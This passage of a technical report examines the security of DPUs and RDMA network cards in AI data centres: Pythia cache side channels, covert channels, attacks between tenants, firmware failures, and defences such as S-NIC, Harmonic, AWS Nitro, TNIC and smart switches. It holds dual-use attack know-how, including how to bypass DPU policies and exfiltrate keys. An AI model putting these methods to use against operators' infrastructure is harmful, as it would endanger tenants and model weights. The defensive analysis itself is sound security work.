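3. The spy reads the patient's page and times the read. If it takes 3 microseconds, nobody else has read the page in the meantime. If it takes 2, someone has, because their read brought the entry back.

The spy was already allowed to read this record, so they learn only that someone else has just used it. That might reveal that the patient has arrived at the other clinic.

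### Pythia

In *Pythia*, Tsai, Payer and Zhang (2019) turned this idea into working attacks on ConnectX-3, ConnectX-4 and ConnectX-5 cards. The main difficulty was the first step, because clearing the whole cache takes a long time.

Timings of reads at carefully chosen addresses suggest that the ConnectX-4's cache has 1,024 sets with room for 128 entries each. That makes 131,072 entries, enough to cover 512 MB of memory in the usual 4-kilobyte pages. Each entry can go into only two of the sets, so an attacker needs to fill 2 × 128 = 256 places instead of all 131,072.

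With 256 reads to clear those places, a round of the attack took 57 microseconds and was right 97% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because the victim read the target page in half of the rounds. The attack was about as accurate on the ConnectX-5. It also worked in CloudLab, a research cloud, while others were using most of the cluster's machines, although its accuracy varied more there.

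Tsai and colleagues then attacked Crail, an open-source data store that uses RDMA. They tried three versions:

| How the attacker clears the cache | Accuracy | Time per round | Does the attacker need a program on the server? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fills it with permission entries | 96% | 19 milliseconds | Yes |
| Fills it with translation entries | 85% | 0.1 milliseconds | Yes |
| Sends only ordinary Crail requests | 79% | 0.3 milliseconds | No |

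The last version is the most worrying, because any customer of the data store could try it.

In all of these tests, the attacker and the victim were on different machines, and the card they shared was in a third, the server that held the data. Renting a whole server therefore doesn't protect a tenant who reads data from a server that others also use. Software on the data server would have trouble noticing the attack, because RDMA reads bypass the server's processor, but an operator could still look for suspicious patterns in the network traffic.

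The attacker can tell that someone read the data, but not which client. They also can't distinguish between items on the same page. In the Crail tests with realistic traffic, each item was 1 kilobyte, so a page held about four.

Mellanox, which made the cards and is now part of NVIDIA, suggested defending against the attack with "protection domains", which limit the areas of memory each connection can use. Tsai and colleagues confirmed that the attack failed when the attacker and victim were in different domains. But with 256 domains, throughput fell by 15% and delays rose by 21%, and all the RDMA applications they knew of used a single domain for speed.

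Tenants in separate VMs normally have separate protection domains and no data in common, so this version of Pythia probably wouldn't work between them. Another version might work, in which the attacker fills part of the cache with entries for their own memory, waits, and then times reads of that memory. Slow reads would show that a neighbour had pushed some of those entries out. Tsai and colleagues considered this possible but did not demonstrate it. This version would reveal less than the original attack, since the attacker would detect activity without knowing which data it involved.

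It is unclear how well either version of the attack would work on a BlueField-3, which contains the newer ConnectX-7. Between the ConnectX-3 and the ConnectX-5, cards got faster at handling requests whose entries they had already cached, while fetching an entry from the host stayed slow. This made the difference in timing easier to measure, and Tsai and colleagues expected the trend to continue. However, NVIDIA may have rearranged the cache since the ConnectX-5. If so, an attacker would first have to work out the new layout.

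### Secret messages between two programs

Two programs can also use timing as a covert channel, a hidden way to communicate. Suppose malware in one tenant's VM has found an encryption key, but the DPU's rules stop it from contacting the attacker's VM. If both VMs are allowed to read from the same memory server, the malware can send the key by making the attacker's reads slower or faster.

Tsai and colleagues sent about 20 kilobits per second this way with a simple version of Pythia. In *Bankrupt Covert Channel* (2020), Ustiugov, Petrov and colleagues reached 74 kilobits per second in CloudLab. Their sender directs many requests at one bank, or section, of the server's memory. The receiver repeatedly reads its own private data in the same bank and measures the delay. The performance counters in the processor and the network card did not reveal the channel.

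At 74 kilobits per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about 3.5 milliseconds, while sending a one-terabyte AI model would take more than three years. The channel is therefore a threat to keys and passwords but not to the weights of large models.

The delay arises in the server's memory, so a better network card wouldn't close this channel. *Bankrupt Covert Channel* attributes the channel partly to the fixed way servers spread addresses across memory banks, which lets a remote sender target one bank. An operator with very sensitive workloads could avoid the problem by giving them their own memory server.

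### When tenants run their own programs on the card

A cloud provider could also rent out space on the card itself, so that a tenant's firewall or traffic filter runs there instead of on the host. In *SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC*, Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues (2024) tested whether such programs would be safe from one another and demonstrated three attacks on two commercial SmartNICs.

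Two of the attacks were on Marvell's LiquidIO. One of this card's operating modes has no operating system kernel and lets every program read and write all of the card's memory. The researchers ran a malicious program alongside an address translator, which rewrites the addresses in packets. The malicious program searched the records of the card's shared buffers, found the translator's packets and corrupted their headers.

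The second attack used the same access to steal another program's inspection rules, which list the patterns that a security program looks for in traffic. An attacker who has these rules knows which attacks the victim would detect and can choose one the rules don't cover.

In the third attack, on Netronome's Agilio, a malicious program repeatedly updated a value in the card's memory until it used up the internal bus's capacity. The whole card crashed, and the researchers had to cut the power to restart it.

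On the LiquidIO, the attacker read and wrote memory that the card had left open, and the attack on the Agilio only stopped the card from working, so none of these attacks is a side channel. But Zhou and colleagues also point out that programs on the Agilio share its encryption accelerators, so one program could tell from delays whether others were encrypting data.

The results don't carry over directly to BlueField. Zhou and colleagues had no BlueField card to test, and they judged its isolation to be the best of any commercial SmartNIC they knew. BlueField's Arm system runs Linux, which normally stops one program from reading another's memory, so the two LiquidIO attacks should fail unless the attacker first gains administrator rights on the card. BlueField can also use TrustZone, an Arm processor feature that prevents Linux from accessing a protected area of memory. According to Zhou and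 colleagues, TrustZone doesn't prevent side channels through shared parts such as the memory bus, or protect a program from the software that manages the protected area.

### How one tenant can slow another

Slowing a neighbour is much easier than spying on one. The attacker only needs to use up something the neighbour depends on, and doesn't need to measure anything or know how the cache is arranged.

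Clouds usually try to stop tenants from slowing each other by limiting each tenant's bandwidth. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding RDMA Microarchitecture Resources for Performance Isolation*, showed that such limits are not enough. They split the bandwidth of a 100-gigabit ConnectX-5 card equally between a victim and an attacker, so the victim should always have had 50 gigabits per second. The attacker then sent only 1 gigabit per second of traffic designed to exhaust one of the card's internal resources, and the victim's speed fell to 2 gigabits per second.

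To find out what was running out, the researchers switched off all protections and tried different kinds of request:

| What the attacker does | What runs out | Victim's speed alone | Victim's speed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatedly cancels registrations of its own memory | Translation and permission cache | 96.6 Gb/s | 48.0 Gb/s |
| Sends "compare-and-swap" requests | Processing units | About 60 million reads a second | About 3 million reads a second |
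| Sends messages that the receiver has not prepared for | Processing units | 97.07 Gb/s | 0.018 Gb/s |

In the first attack, the attacker sends no data over the network, so a bandwidth limit cannot stop it. NVIDIA told the researchers that the card prioritized these cancellations over other work, and that the cancellations made other requests miss the cache far more often.

A compare-and-swap request changes a value in another machine's memory only if the value is still what the sender expects. The message is tiny, but handling it takes the card much more work than a plain read. When the attacker sent plain reads instead, the victim kept half of its speed, about 30 million reads a second.

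The third attack abuses error handling. For some kinds of message, the receiving program must set aside a buffer in advance. If it hasn't, the card must handle the error, and on the ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 this stopped the card from processing anyone's traffic. The attacker can easily cause the error because they control both the sender and the receiver.

The PCIe link can also run out before the network does. Sending a 29-byte message takes 127 bytes on the network, including headers. On the PCIe link it takes at least 189 bytes, because the host also has to notify the card and give it instructions. To fill a 100-gigabit network with such messages, the PCIe link would have to carry

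100 × 189 / 127 = 148.8 gigabits per second,

but the link in the test had a capacity of only 128. An attacker who sends messages of an awkward size can therefore use more of the link than their network traffic suggests.

The researchers collected these attacks in a test suite called Husky and ran it against the available protections. SR-IOV, the standard that gives each VM its own VF, stopped the third attack in its original form, but a variant using a different connection type still worked. Separate hardware queues for each tenant didn't help much either. Both protections divide the network bandwidth, but neither limits how much of the cache a tenant may use.

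Husky also included a test that matters for AI. When many GPUs train a model together, they regularly combine their results in an operation called allreduce, and none can continue until all have finished. The researchers ran allreduce on four servers, without GPUs, and placed the attacker's VMs on two of them. They switched on both SR-IOV and separate queues:

| What the attacker exhausts | Attacker's network traffic | Effect on allreduce |
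| --- | --- | --- |
| Network bandwidth | About 50 Gb/s | Negligible |
| PCIe link | Almost 50 Gb/s | 27.3% slower |
| Caches | Under 7 Gb/s | Almost half as fast |
| Processing units | Under 0.5 Gb/s | Stopped |

An attacker who shares a card with only part of a training job can delay the whole job. The most damaging attack also used the least bandwidth, so an operator who looks only for heavy traffic would probably miss it.

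Other manufacturers' cards had similar problems. The error-handling attack broke the victim's connections on Intel's E810. It had no effect on Chelsio's T62100, but another tenant who sent many read requests cut write speed on that card by 73%.

NVIDIA reproduced all the findings and planned firmware changes for several of them. A year later, *Harmonic* (Lou, Kong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tests on a ConnectX-6 Dx and found that new firmware had fixed one version of the error-handling attack. Cancelling registrations had almost no effect, though the card ran at only 25 gigabits per second, which may have hidden the problem. An attacker who sent requests similar to compare-and-swap could still cut a victim's speed by 38%.

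### What is known about BlueField

There appear to be few published tests on BlueField itself. The clearest, *Noisy Neighbor* (2025), describes attacks on containers that share a BlueField-3. In the worst cases, a victim lost 93.9% of its bandwidth, and its delays grew by a factor of 1,117. The attacks also raised the cache miss rate by up to 115%, so caches were at least part of the cause.

*Noisy Neighbor* is about slowing other tenants and doesn't show that one can spy on another. But a side channel only works if one tenant's activity measurably affects another's speed, and the effects in the paper are very large. That makes spying between tenants on a BlueField-3 more plausible, although an attacker would still have to separate the victim's activity from everything else that affects the card.

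The best evidence for BlueField-2 is indirect. Its network engine is a ConnectX-6 Dx, the model Lou and colleagues used. Kong and colleagues also tested that model and got results similar to those for the ConnectX-5. BlueField-2 cards with firmware from that time were probably vulnerable too.

How many tenants these attacks could affect depends on how clouds rent out RDMA. In 2023, Kong and colleagues knew of no cloud that let several customers use RDMA through one standard card. Customers who wanted RDMA had to rent the whole machine. By November 2025, RDMA carried about 85% of the traffic in Azure, according to Microsoft, but that figure includes traffic from Microsoft's own storage systems, so it doesn't show how often customers share a card.

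### Giving each tenant a fixed share

Zhou and colleagues propose a new kind of card, S-NIC, that would prevent both spying and slowing by dividing almost everything into fixed shares. Each tenant's program gets:

- its own processor cores and its own area of memory, which even the card's operating system can't read
- its own part of every cache
- its own group of circuits within each accelerator
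- its own buffers for incoming and outgoing packets
- its own time slots on the internal bus

Letting each tenant use the bus only in its own time slots wastes some time but hides what the other tenants are doing. If four tenants share the bus, each waits just as long when the other three are idle as when they are busy, so the wait reveals nothing about them. The card also loses time at the end of each slot, because it has to stop accepting new requests early enough for the last ones to finish.

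The cache shares have to be strict as well. Some server processors let an operator limit which part of a cache a program can write to, but the program can still read from all of it. That is enough for a timing attack, so S-NIC also blocks reads outside the program's share.

S-NIC exists only as a design. The researchers estimate that it would add up to 8.89% to the chip's area and 11.45% to its power use. These percentages are relative to a small four-core Arm processor, so they would probably be lower for a larger chip. With S-NIC, one core of a LiquidIO card would cost about $42.53 to buy and run over three years instead of $38.97, which is still much less than the $163.56 for a core of the host's processor.

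The researchers used a simulation to estimate the effect on speed, which depends on how many programs share the card:

| Programs on the card | Average slowdown | Slowdown in the worst 1% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.93% | At least 1.66% |
| 8 | 3.41% | At least 5.12% |
| 16 | 9.44% | At least 13.71% |

These figures don't include the capacity left unused when a program is idle. An idle program's cores and memory can't be lent to a busy one, because other programs could then detect that it was idle. An operator would have to start and stop programs as demand changed, or leave part of the card unused.

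### Limiting what each tenant uses

Harmonic, a system by Lou and colleagues, lets tenants keep sharing the whole card, but measures how much each one uses and slows down those who take too much.

Harmonic uses a special PCIe switch between the card and the host to limit tenants who use more than their share of the cache or the PCIe link. RDMA keeps each tenant's data at fixed physical addresses, so the switch can identify the tenant from the address in each request. When a tenant exceeds their share, Harmonic sends the card the message that normally warns of network congestion, and the card slows that tenant with a mechanism it already has.

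In tests with two tenants, each kept at least 80% of its guaranteed speed under every Husky attack still relevant to that card. Redis, a popular database, ran up to 1.4 times as fast under attack as with the best existing protections. The prototype increased the time for a small read from 3.3 to 5.6 microseconds. Lou and colleagues blame this mostly on the reconfigurable chip they used, and expect most of the delay to disappear if a manufacturer builds the functions into the card. An unnamed large technology company was already adding parts of the design to its next network card.

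Harmonic doesn't stop spying, because the tenants still share one cache and an attacker who stays within the usage limits can keep timing it. Harmonic also takes up to a millisecond to react to overuse, which is long enough for about 17 rounds of the Pythia attack.

S-NIC's fixed shares would do more against spying, but they may not suit RDMA. Lou and colleagues rejected fixed shares because RDMA programs depend heavily on the card's caches and could slow down drastically with only a small part of them. S-NIC's simulated slowdowns are small partly because the researchers tested firewalls, address translators and similar programs, many of which look mainly at packet headers and need little cache. Neither paper tests a card that divides its RDMA caches between tenants, so the slowdown from closing Pythia's channel in hardware is unknown.

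### If only the operator's code runs on the card

The three attacks on the LiquidIO and the Agilio start from a program that the attacker runs on the card, and most of the BlueField setups described so far don't let tenants run programs there. Zhou and colleagues warn that the operator's own programs can still endanger one another if one has a flaw or an attacker takes it over.

It doesn't prevent Pythia or the Husky attacks, which don't require the attacker to run code on the card. The attacker sends ordinary RDMA requests, and the network engine has to handle them regardless of who owns the software on the Arm cores.

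The operator's software can also create shared resources. If one tenant opens thousands of connections at once, a neighbour's new connections may have to wait for the software switch on the Arm cores. The neighbour could measure that wait and infer that someone on the server had become busy. This scenario is an inference from the design, and a tenant could learn little from the wait. A cap on each port's slow-path packets should shorten the wait but may not remove it.

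The risk depends more on how the cloud rents out its servers:

| Arrangement | Spying | Slowing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several tenants run programs on one card | Demonstrated on LiquidIO, through open memory. Side channels are possible on BlueField | Demonstrated on Agilio |
| Several tenants use one card, and only the operator's code runs on it | Possible through the RDMA caches, but not demonstrated on BlueField | Demonstrated on BlueField-3 with containers |
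| One tenant has the whole server and its card | Possible through the card of a data server that others also use | Possible through shared data servers and the network |

Tenants can slow each other through the network even if they share no card or server. *LoRDMA*, a 2024 paper, describes an attack in which short bursts of traffic trigger an RDMA network's congestion controls. These controls pause links and signal senders to slow down, which slows other tenants' traffic several switches away.

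The simplest protection for an operator is to give each tenant who needs RDMA their own card, which in practice usually means a whole server. Kong and colleagues advised cloud providers not to let tenants share RDMA cards until a protection could pass the Husky tests. Harmonic has since passed the tests that still applied to its card, but only as a prototype running at 25 gigabits per second, while a BlueField-3 runs at up to 400.

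## Is it safer to put security enforcement in one device?

Moving enforcement to a DPU usually makes a server safer against an intruder on the host. But a flaw or a faulty update in the card can undo that protection or cut the server off from the network.

"One device" is slightly misleading, since a data centre with 1,000 servers has at least 1,000 cards, and compromising one doesn't automatically give an attacker the others. Enforcement is still concentrated, because each card does many jobs and all the cards share firmware and management software.

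### What a second barrier adds

An intruder who takes over a host's operating system can delete a firewall that runs there. If the rules are on a locked DPU instead, the intruder has to break into a second system. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of taking over the host and then a 5% chance of getting past the DPU. The chance of both is 0.5%, a twentieth of the 10% risk with a firewall on the host.

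The rules also stay in force after an attacker first breaks into the server. The card can still block traffic to forbidden destinations, record connections and, if necessary, isolate the server while the operator investigates.

An operator could instead protect the rules by putting them in a central firewall, which no host controls. Cisco, which sells a firewall for BlueField, argues that central appliances become bottlenecks in AI data centres because nearly all traffic from users and storage needs inspection. The potential load supports this argument, since a thousand servers with 400-gigabit ports could together send 400 terabits per second. A central firewall also concentrates risk more than a DPU in every server does, because one failure affects everyone behind it.

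The second barrier is weaker if the same attack works on both sides. BlueField runs Ubuntu, and many hosts also run Linux, so both could share a kernel flaw. An intruder would still need a way to run a program on the card or reach a vulnerable service there. An intruder who starts from the management network doesn't have to compromise the host.

### Testing NVIDIA's claim

BlueField isolates its security functions from the system they protect. But NVIDIA goes too far when it writes, in a 2026 post, that because of this isolation attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the security policies BlueField enforces.

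Attackers may be able to tamper with the policies. The flaws described by INCIBE and Cyber Security News could each let a VM user run code on an unpatched card, and someone who can do that can probably change the card's policies. On a card in its default mode, a host administrator can change them without exploiting a flaw.

Attackers can also bypass the policies, most simply by sending data over NVLink, which doesn't pass through the card. They might instead use a compromised kernel to falsify the data Argus reads, which could make DOCA Vault apply an intact policy to the wrong process.

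Other vendors make similar claims. Akamai, which sells microsegmentation software, describes security controls on a BlueField as "immune to host-level vulnerabilities". On the same page, it also calls the policies "tamper-resistant", which is easier to defend. The evidence supports a narrower claim than NVIDIA's: on a patched card in zero-trust mode, taking over the host does not by itself let an attacker change the rules for traffic that passes through the card.

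### Many functions behind one boundary

A BlueField can read the host's memory, decide which files a process may open, supply the host's drives and filter its traffic. NVIDIA presents it as an advantage that these services share data and enforcement functions. If they ran on separate devices, an attacker who broke into the firewall would control only the firewall, but on one card that attacker can control all of them by gaining administrator rights on the Arm system.

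Security companies are adding their own software to BlueField. KBI.Media's *Fortinet Delivers Isolated Infrastructure Acceleration for the AI Factory with NVIDIA* (2025) announced that FortiGate VM, a complete virtual firewall, runs directly on BlueField-3. In January 2026, NVIDIA listed nine companies whose software it had validated for a data centre design that includes BlueField, among them Check Point, F5 and Palo Alto Networks. Some of these products may only use data from the card rather than run on it. Cisco planned a general release of its BlueField firewall for the last quarter of 2026, with more network services to follow.

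A firewall is a natural target because it has to interpret data that attackers send. Moving it from the host to the card doesn't create new flaws in the firewall, and separates it from an intruder on the host. But a flaw that would have exposed one host's operating system may now expose the card that is supposed to contain that host. An operator can limit the damage by running each security product in its own VM or container with few privileges, although containers share the card's kernel.

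### When the card fails

If all of a server's traffic passes through a DPU, the server goes offline when the card fails. Broadcom's *NVIDIA BlueField-2 DPU Failure with PCI Fatal Error* describes a fault in which the host stops detecting the card and loses the card's network connections. An ordinary restart may not restore the card, so Broadcom tells administrators to cut the power.

Ordinary network cards break too, and repairing a single broken card is routine. A firmware defect is more worrying because every card running the affected version has it. Dell's *PowerEdge* describes a defect that could stop servers from detecting their BlueField-3 cards. The sample log shows failures on three days between May and July 2025. NVIDIA fixed the defect in firmware released that August.

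A bad update can hit many servers at once. On 9 June 2025, a scheduled operating system update restarted the network service on many of the GPU servers that OpenAI rents in the cloud. The restart conflicted with another networking program and removed all routes from those servers, so they lost their connections. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. OpenAI said recovery was delayed partly because it had no emergency tool for restoring network access.

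That update was to the host's operating system and did not involve DPUs. But a DPU also runs Linux and holds routes for its server, so a faulty update to a fleet of DPUs could have the same effect.

### A fleet of 1,000 servers

A simple calculation shows why shared flaws matter. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 hosts independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, and that there is a 5% chance that an intruder on a host can get past its card.

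The 5% can mean two things. If the cards' flaws are independent, each card has its own 5% chance of being crossable. If the cards share one possible flaw, there is a 5% chance that all of them are crossable and a 95% chance that none are. The expected number of crossings is the same in both cases:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5.

With independent flaws, each server has a 0.5% chance of a crossing, so the chance of at least one in the fleet is

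1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected crossings | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one | 99.3% | 5% |
| Usual number if there are any | About 5 | About 100 |

If the rules were on the hosts instead, the intruders could remove them from all of the roughly 100 compromised servers every time. So even when the DPUs share a flaw, about as many servers lose their rules as would without DPUs. But the attacker gains more from each server, because control of the card may give access to the management network and survive a wipe of the host. A flaw reachable from the management network might expose all 1,000 cards, not just 100.

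If every server holds a complete copy of a model, a thief can steal the weights by getting past just one card. A shared flaw is then much better for the operator than independent flaws, because the chance that the thief gets past at least one card is 5% rather than 99.3%.

The advantage shrinks if fewer servers hold the model. With complete copies on only ten servers, the chance of a crossing at one or more of them is 4.9% with independent flaws and 3.3% with a shared one. The advantage reverses if the model is split between two servers and the thief has to cross both cards. The chance of that is 1 in 40,000 with independent flaws and 1 in 2,000 with a shared one, because a flaw that works on one card also works on the other.

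In a **fleet-wide outage**, the number of cards affected at once matters most. An operator can replace five servers without customers noticing, but losing 100 together is a serious incident. A bad update could disconnect all 1,000 servers because it doesn't need a compromised host. Identical firmware is therefore a bigger concern for outages than for the theft of a model that every server holds.

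If half the cards came from another manufacturer, a flaw in one product would expose about 50 compromised servers instead of 100. But using two products would also make it more likely that at least one has a flaw. If each has a 5% chance, the combined chance rises to 9.75%.

Real fleets have both kinds of weakness. Cards with the same firmware share its flaws, while a mistake in one card's settings may affect only that card. The 5% probably also differs between the two cases. Attackers have more reason to look for a flaw that works on every card, but the manufacturer can fix such a flaw with one patch.

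### Amazon's separate components

Amazon Web Services (AWS) also enforces security on cards in its Nitro system, but divides the work among several components. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, a main card called the Nitro Controller manages the server, and some servers have additional cards for networking and storage.

A separate security chip on the main board stops the server's processors from changing firmware, which matters when a bare-metal customer controls those processors. At start-up, the chip keeps the processors switched off until the controller has checked its own software and the server's firmware. If the controller's software has changed, AWS removes the server from service.

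When customers rent VMs, a small hypervisor divides up the server. It has no network software, general file system or command line, and it only responds to the controller. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that any attempt by the hypervisor to start communicating would therefore indicate a flaw or a break-in and trigger an alarm. An attack from a host on a BlueField is harder to spot this way, because hosts send their cards commands all the time.

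AWS says nobody, including its most privileged staff, can log in to these servers. Engineers have to use a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. A stolen administrator password is therefore less useful here than on a card that accepts ordinary Linux logins.

NCC Group, a British security company hired by AWS, reviewed these claims in late 2022. According to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), it examined the architecture, focusing on specific claims about the management interfaces. Liguori, an AWS vice president, reports in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that NCC Group "found no gaps" in the design that would compromise the claims. The review is good evidence that the design makes sense, but it can't rule out mistakes in the code.

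AWS has since tried to prove parts of the code correct. It says it has proved that the controller's parser for network messages has no memory errors, the class of mistake behind several BlueField flaws. In June 2026 it released the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of the hypervisor that keeps VMs apart. The engine's machine-checked proof is 330,000 lines long, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026).

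According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proof covers only the commands for starting, running and shutting down a VM, and it assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly. The engine runs only on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

Nitro still requires trust in the cards. They hold the keys for network and storage encryption, so an attacker who controlled one might be able to read the data it encrypts. The cards also share a chip design and base firmware, so a flaw in either could affect several of them.

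The main drawback is how much an operator has to build. Amazon bought a chip company, Annapurna Labs, and employs dedicated firmware teams, which few operators could afford. Because engineers can't log in, they also have to prepare a tool for every repair in advance. Liguori acknowledges that AWS expected the design to cause operational difficulties. Customers have to accept a single company's hardware and software.

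### A trusted core of 2,114 lines

A more radical way to reduce what must be trusted is to give the card a single small security job. Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) built *TNIC*, a network card that proves who sent each message and the order in which messages were sent.

For each connection, the card holds a secret key and a counter that the host can't change. When the host sends a message, the card attaches the counter's value and a code calculated from the message, the counter, the card's identity and the key. The receiving card recalculates the code and accepts the message only if the codes match and the counter has the next expected value.

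Suppose a hacked server tries to send one database copy a message that an account holds $100 and another copy a message that it holds nothing. The card gives the two messages different numbers, say 7 and 8. The copy that receives only message 8 rejects it because message 7 is missing. The hacked server can still send false data, but it has to send the same false data to every copy, which makes it easier to detect. Three machines are then enough to tolerate one hacked member, instead of the usual four.

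The trusted part of TNIC is 2,114 lines of hardware code. Giantsidi and colleagues compare this with about 2.3 million lines for a design that runs the whole application and its operating system in a protected area of the processor. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an operating system does far more than TNIC. The researchers also used a proof tool to verify a model of the card's protocols.

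TNIC's messages take 3 to 20 times as long as ordinary RDMA messages on the same kind of hardware, mainly because the card calculates the codes. One card supports only about 32 connections, too few for a large AI cluster. TNIC doesn't filter traffic or hide its contents, so it can't replace a DPU's firewall or prevent the theft of weights. The prototype runs on a reconfigurable chip, and the researchers had to simulate its delays when they tested complete applications.

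### Leaving the card only ciphertext

End-to-end encryption hides traffic from an attacker on the network card only if the card doesn't do the encrypting. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) explains that a program can hand encryption to the card only if it trusts the card, and that otherwise the host's processor has to do it.

That can reduce performance. Kfoury and colleagues cite a test in which IPsec encryption on a BlueField was ten times as fast as in software. *RoCE BALBOA* discusses a specialized protocol for secure RDMA that reached only 25 gigabits per second.

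The cost also depends on the processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that one core of a recent Intel server processor could encrypt about 13.9 gigabytes (111 gigabits) per second. Encrypting enough traffic to fill a 400-gigabit port would take at least four cores, not counting other networking work. At the rent Microsoft reported in 2018, four cores cost up to $3,600 a year.

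The host also has to keep its keys out of the card's reach, with a strict IOMMU or confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured the cost of confidential computing on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs:

| Workload | Slowdown |
| --- | --- |
| Running a model, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Running a model, standard software with poor settings | 30–40% |
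| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The poor settings matter because every command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer with encryption. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 commands for each step, encryption made the GPU take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. Bundling doesn't help much with training, where the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

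Earlier results were much worse. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training the language model GPT-2-XL on four protected GPUs took 3.03 times as long as without protection, even with data combined into fewer, larger messages. The two tests used different models and setups, so comparing them doesn't measure progress precisely.

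Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, which is what a DPU carries. They expect RDMA to be harder to combine with confidential computing. The overhead of hiding a large cluster's traffic from its network cards is therefore still unclear.

Encryption also makes the DPU less useful. The card can still filter by address and port, but a firewall on the card can't look for attacks inside encrypted messages. The encryption that keeps a tenant's messages private also hides those of an intruder on the host.

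### A second enforcement point in the switch

An operator can also check traffic in the network switch, so an attacker who takes over a DPU and deletes its rules would still have to get past the switch's checks.

Cisco sells "smart switches" that can track connections and enforce rules between parts of a network. They contain DPUs made by AMD, according to Digitalisation World's *Cisco 'redefines' data centre architecture*. A flaw in BlueField's firmware is therefore unlikely to exist in these switches.

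In the example with one shared flaw, suppose the switches have their own 5% chance of a flaw, independent of the cards'. The chance that an attacker can get past both is then 5% × 5% = 0.25%, instead of 5%. This greatly reduces the risk of weight theft, as long as the thief has to send the weights through that switch. But the switch can't protect the host's memory from the card, and it can't check traffic that stays inside a server or travels over NVLink.

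One drawback is limited capacity. Cisco's *Next Gen Security Smart Switches for the AI Data Center* (2025) lists a switch with 24 ports of 100 gigabits per second each but only 800 gigabits per second of security services. If every port were busy, the switch could inspect only a third of the traffic. An operator could reserve inspection for the servers that hold model weights.

The second check also has to be independent in practice. Cisco advertises that customers can "define policy once and enforce it everywhere", including on BlueField cards. This keeps the rules consistent, but one wrong rule or one stolen administrator account could weaken every enforcement point. Separate rules and accounts would avoid that, but they would take more work and create more chances to block legitimate traffic.

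*SADRA* puts the second check at the memory that a server wants to use. A card there verifies which server sent a request and what that server may access. *SADRA* requires a card at the memory and another on the requesting server, and it assumes that both are trustworthy. If the requesting server's card were compromised, it could probably misuse all of that server's permissions, but not another server's. In a test with a recommendation model, the checks reduced throughput by at most 1.8%.

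### Keeping one update from stopping everything

None of these designs protects much against a bad update. AWS can update each Nitro card separately, which helps, but encryption and TNIC make no difference. A smart switch adds another device that can disconnect servers.

A cheaper remedy is to update in stages. An operator with 1,000 cards might update ten, wait two days, update another hundred, wait two more days, and then update the rest. A fault that appears quickly would disconnect ten servers instead of 1,000. But if the update fixes a security flaw, 890 cards stay vulnerable for four more days. An operator may have to go faster if attackers already know about the flaw.

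The operator also needs a way to repair cards that have lost their network connection. OpenAI lacked such a way to repair its servers. BlueField's BMC provides one for the cards, but attackers could use it too, so the operator has to keep it working for emergencies and guard it closely the rest of the time.
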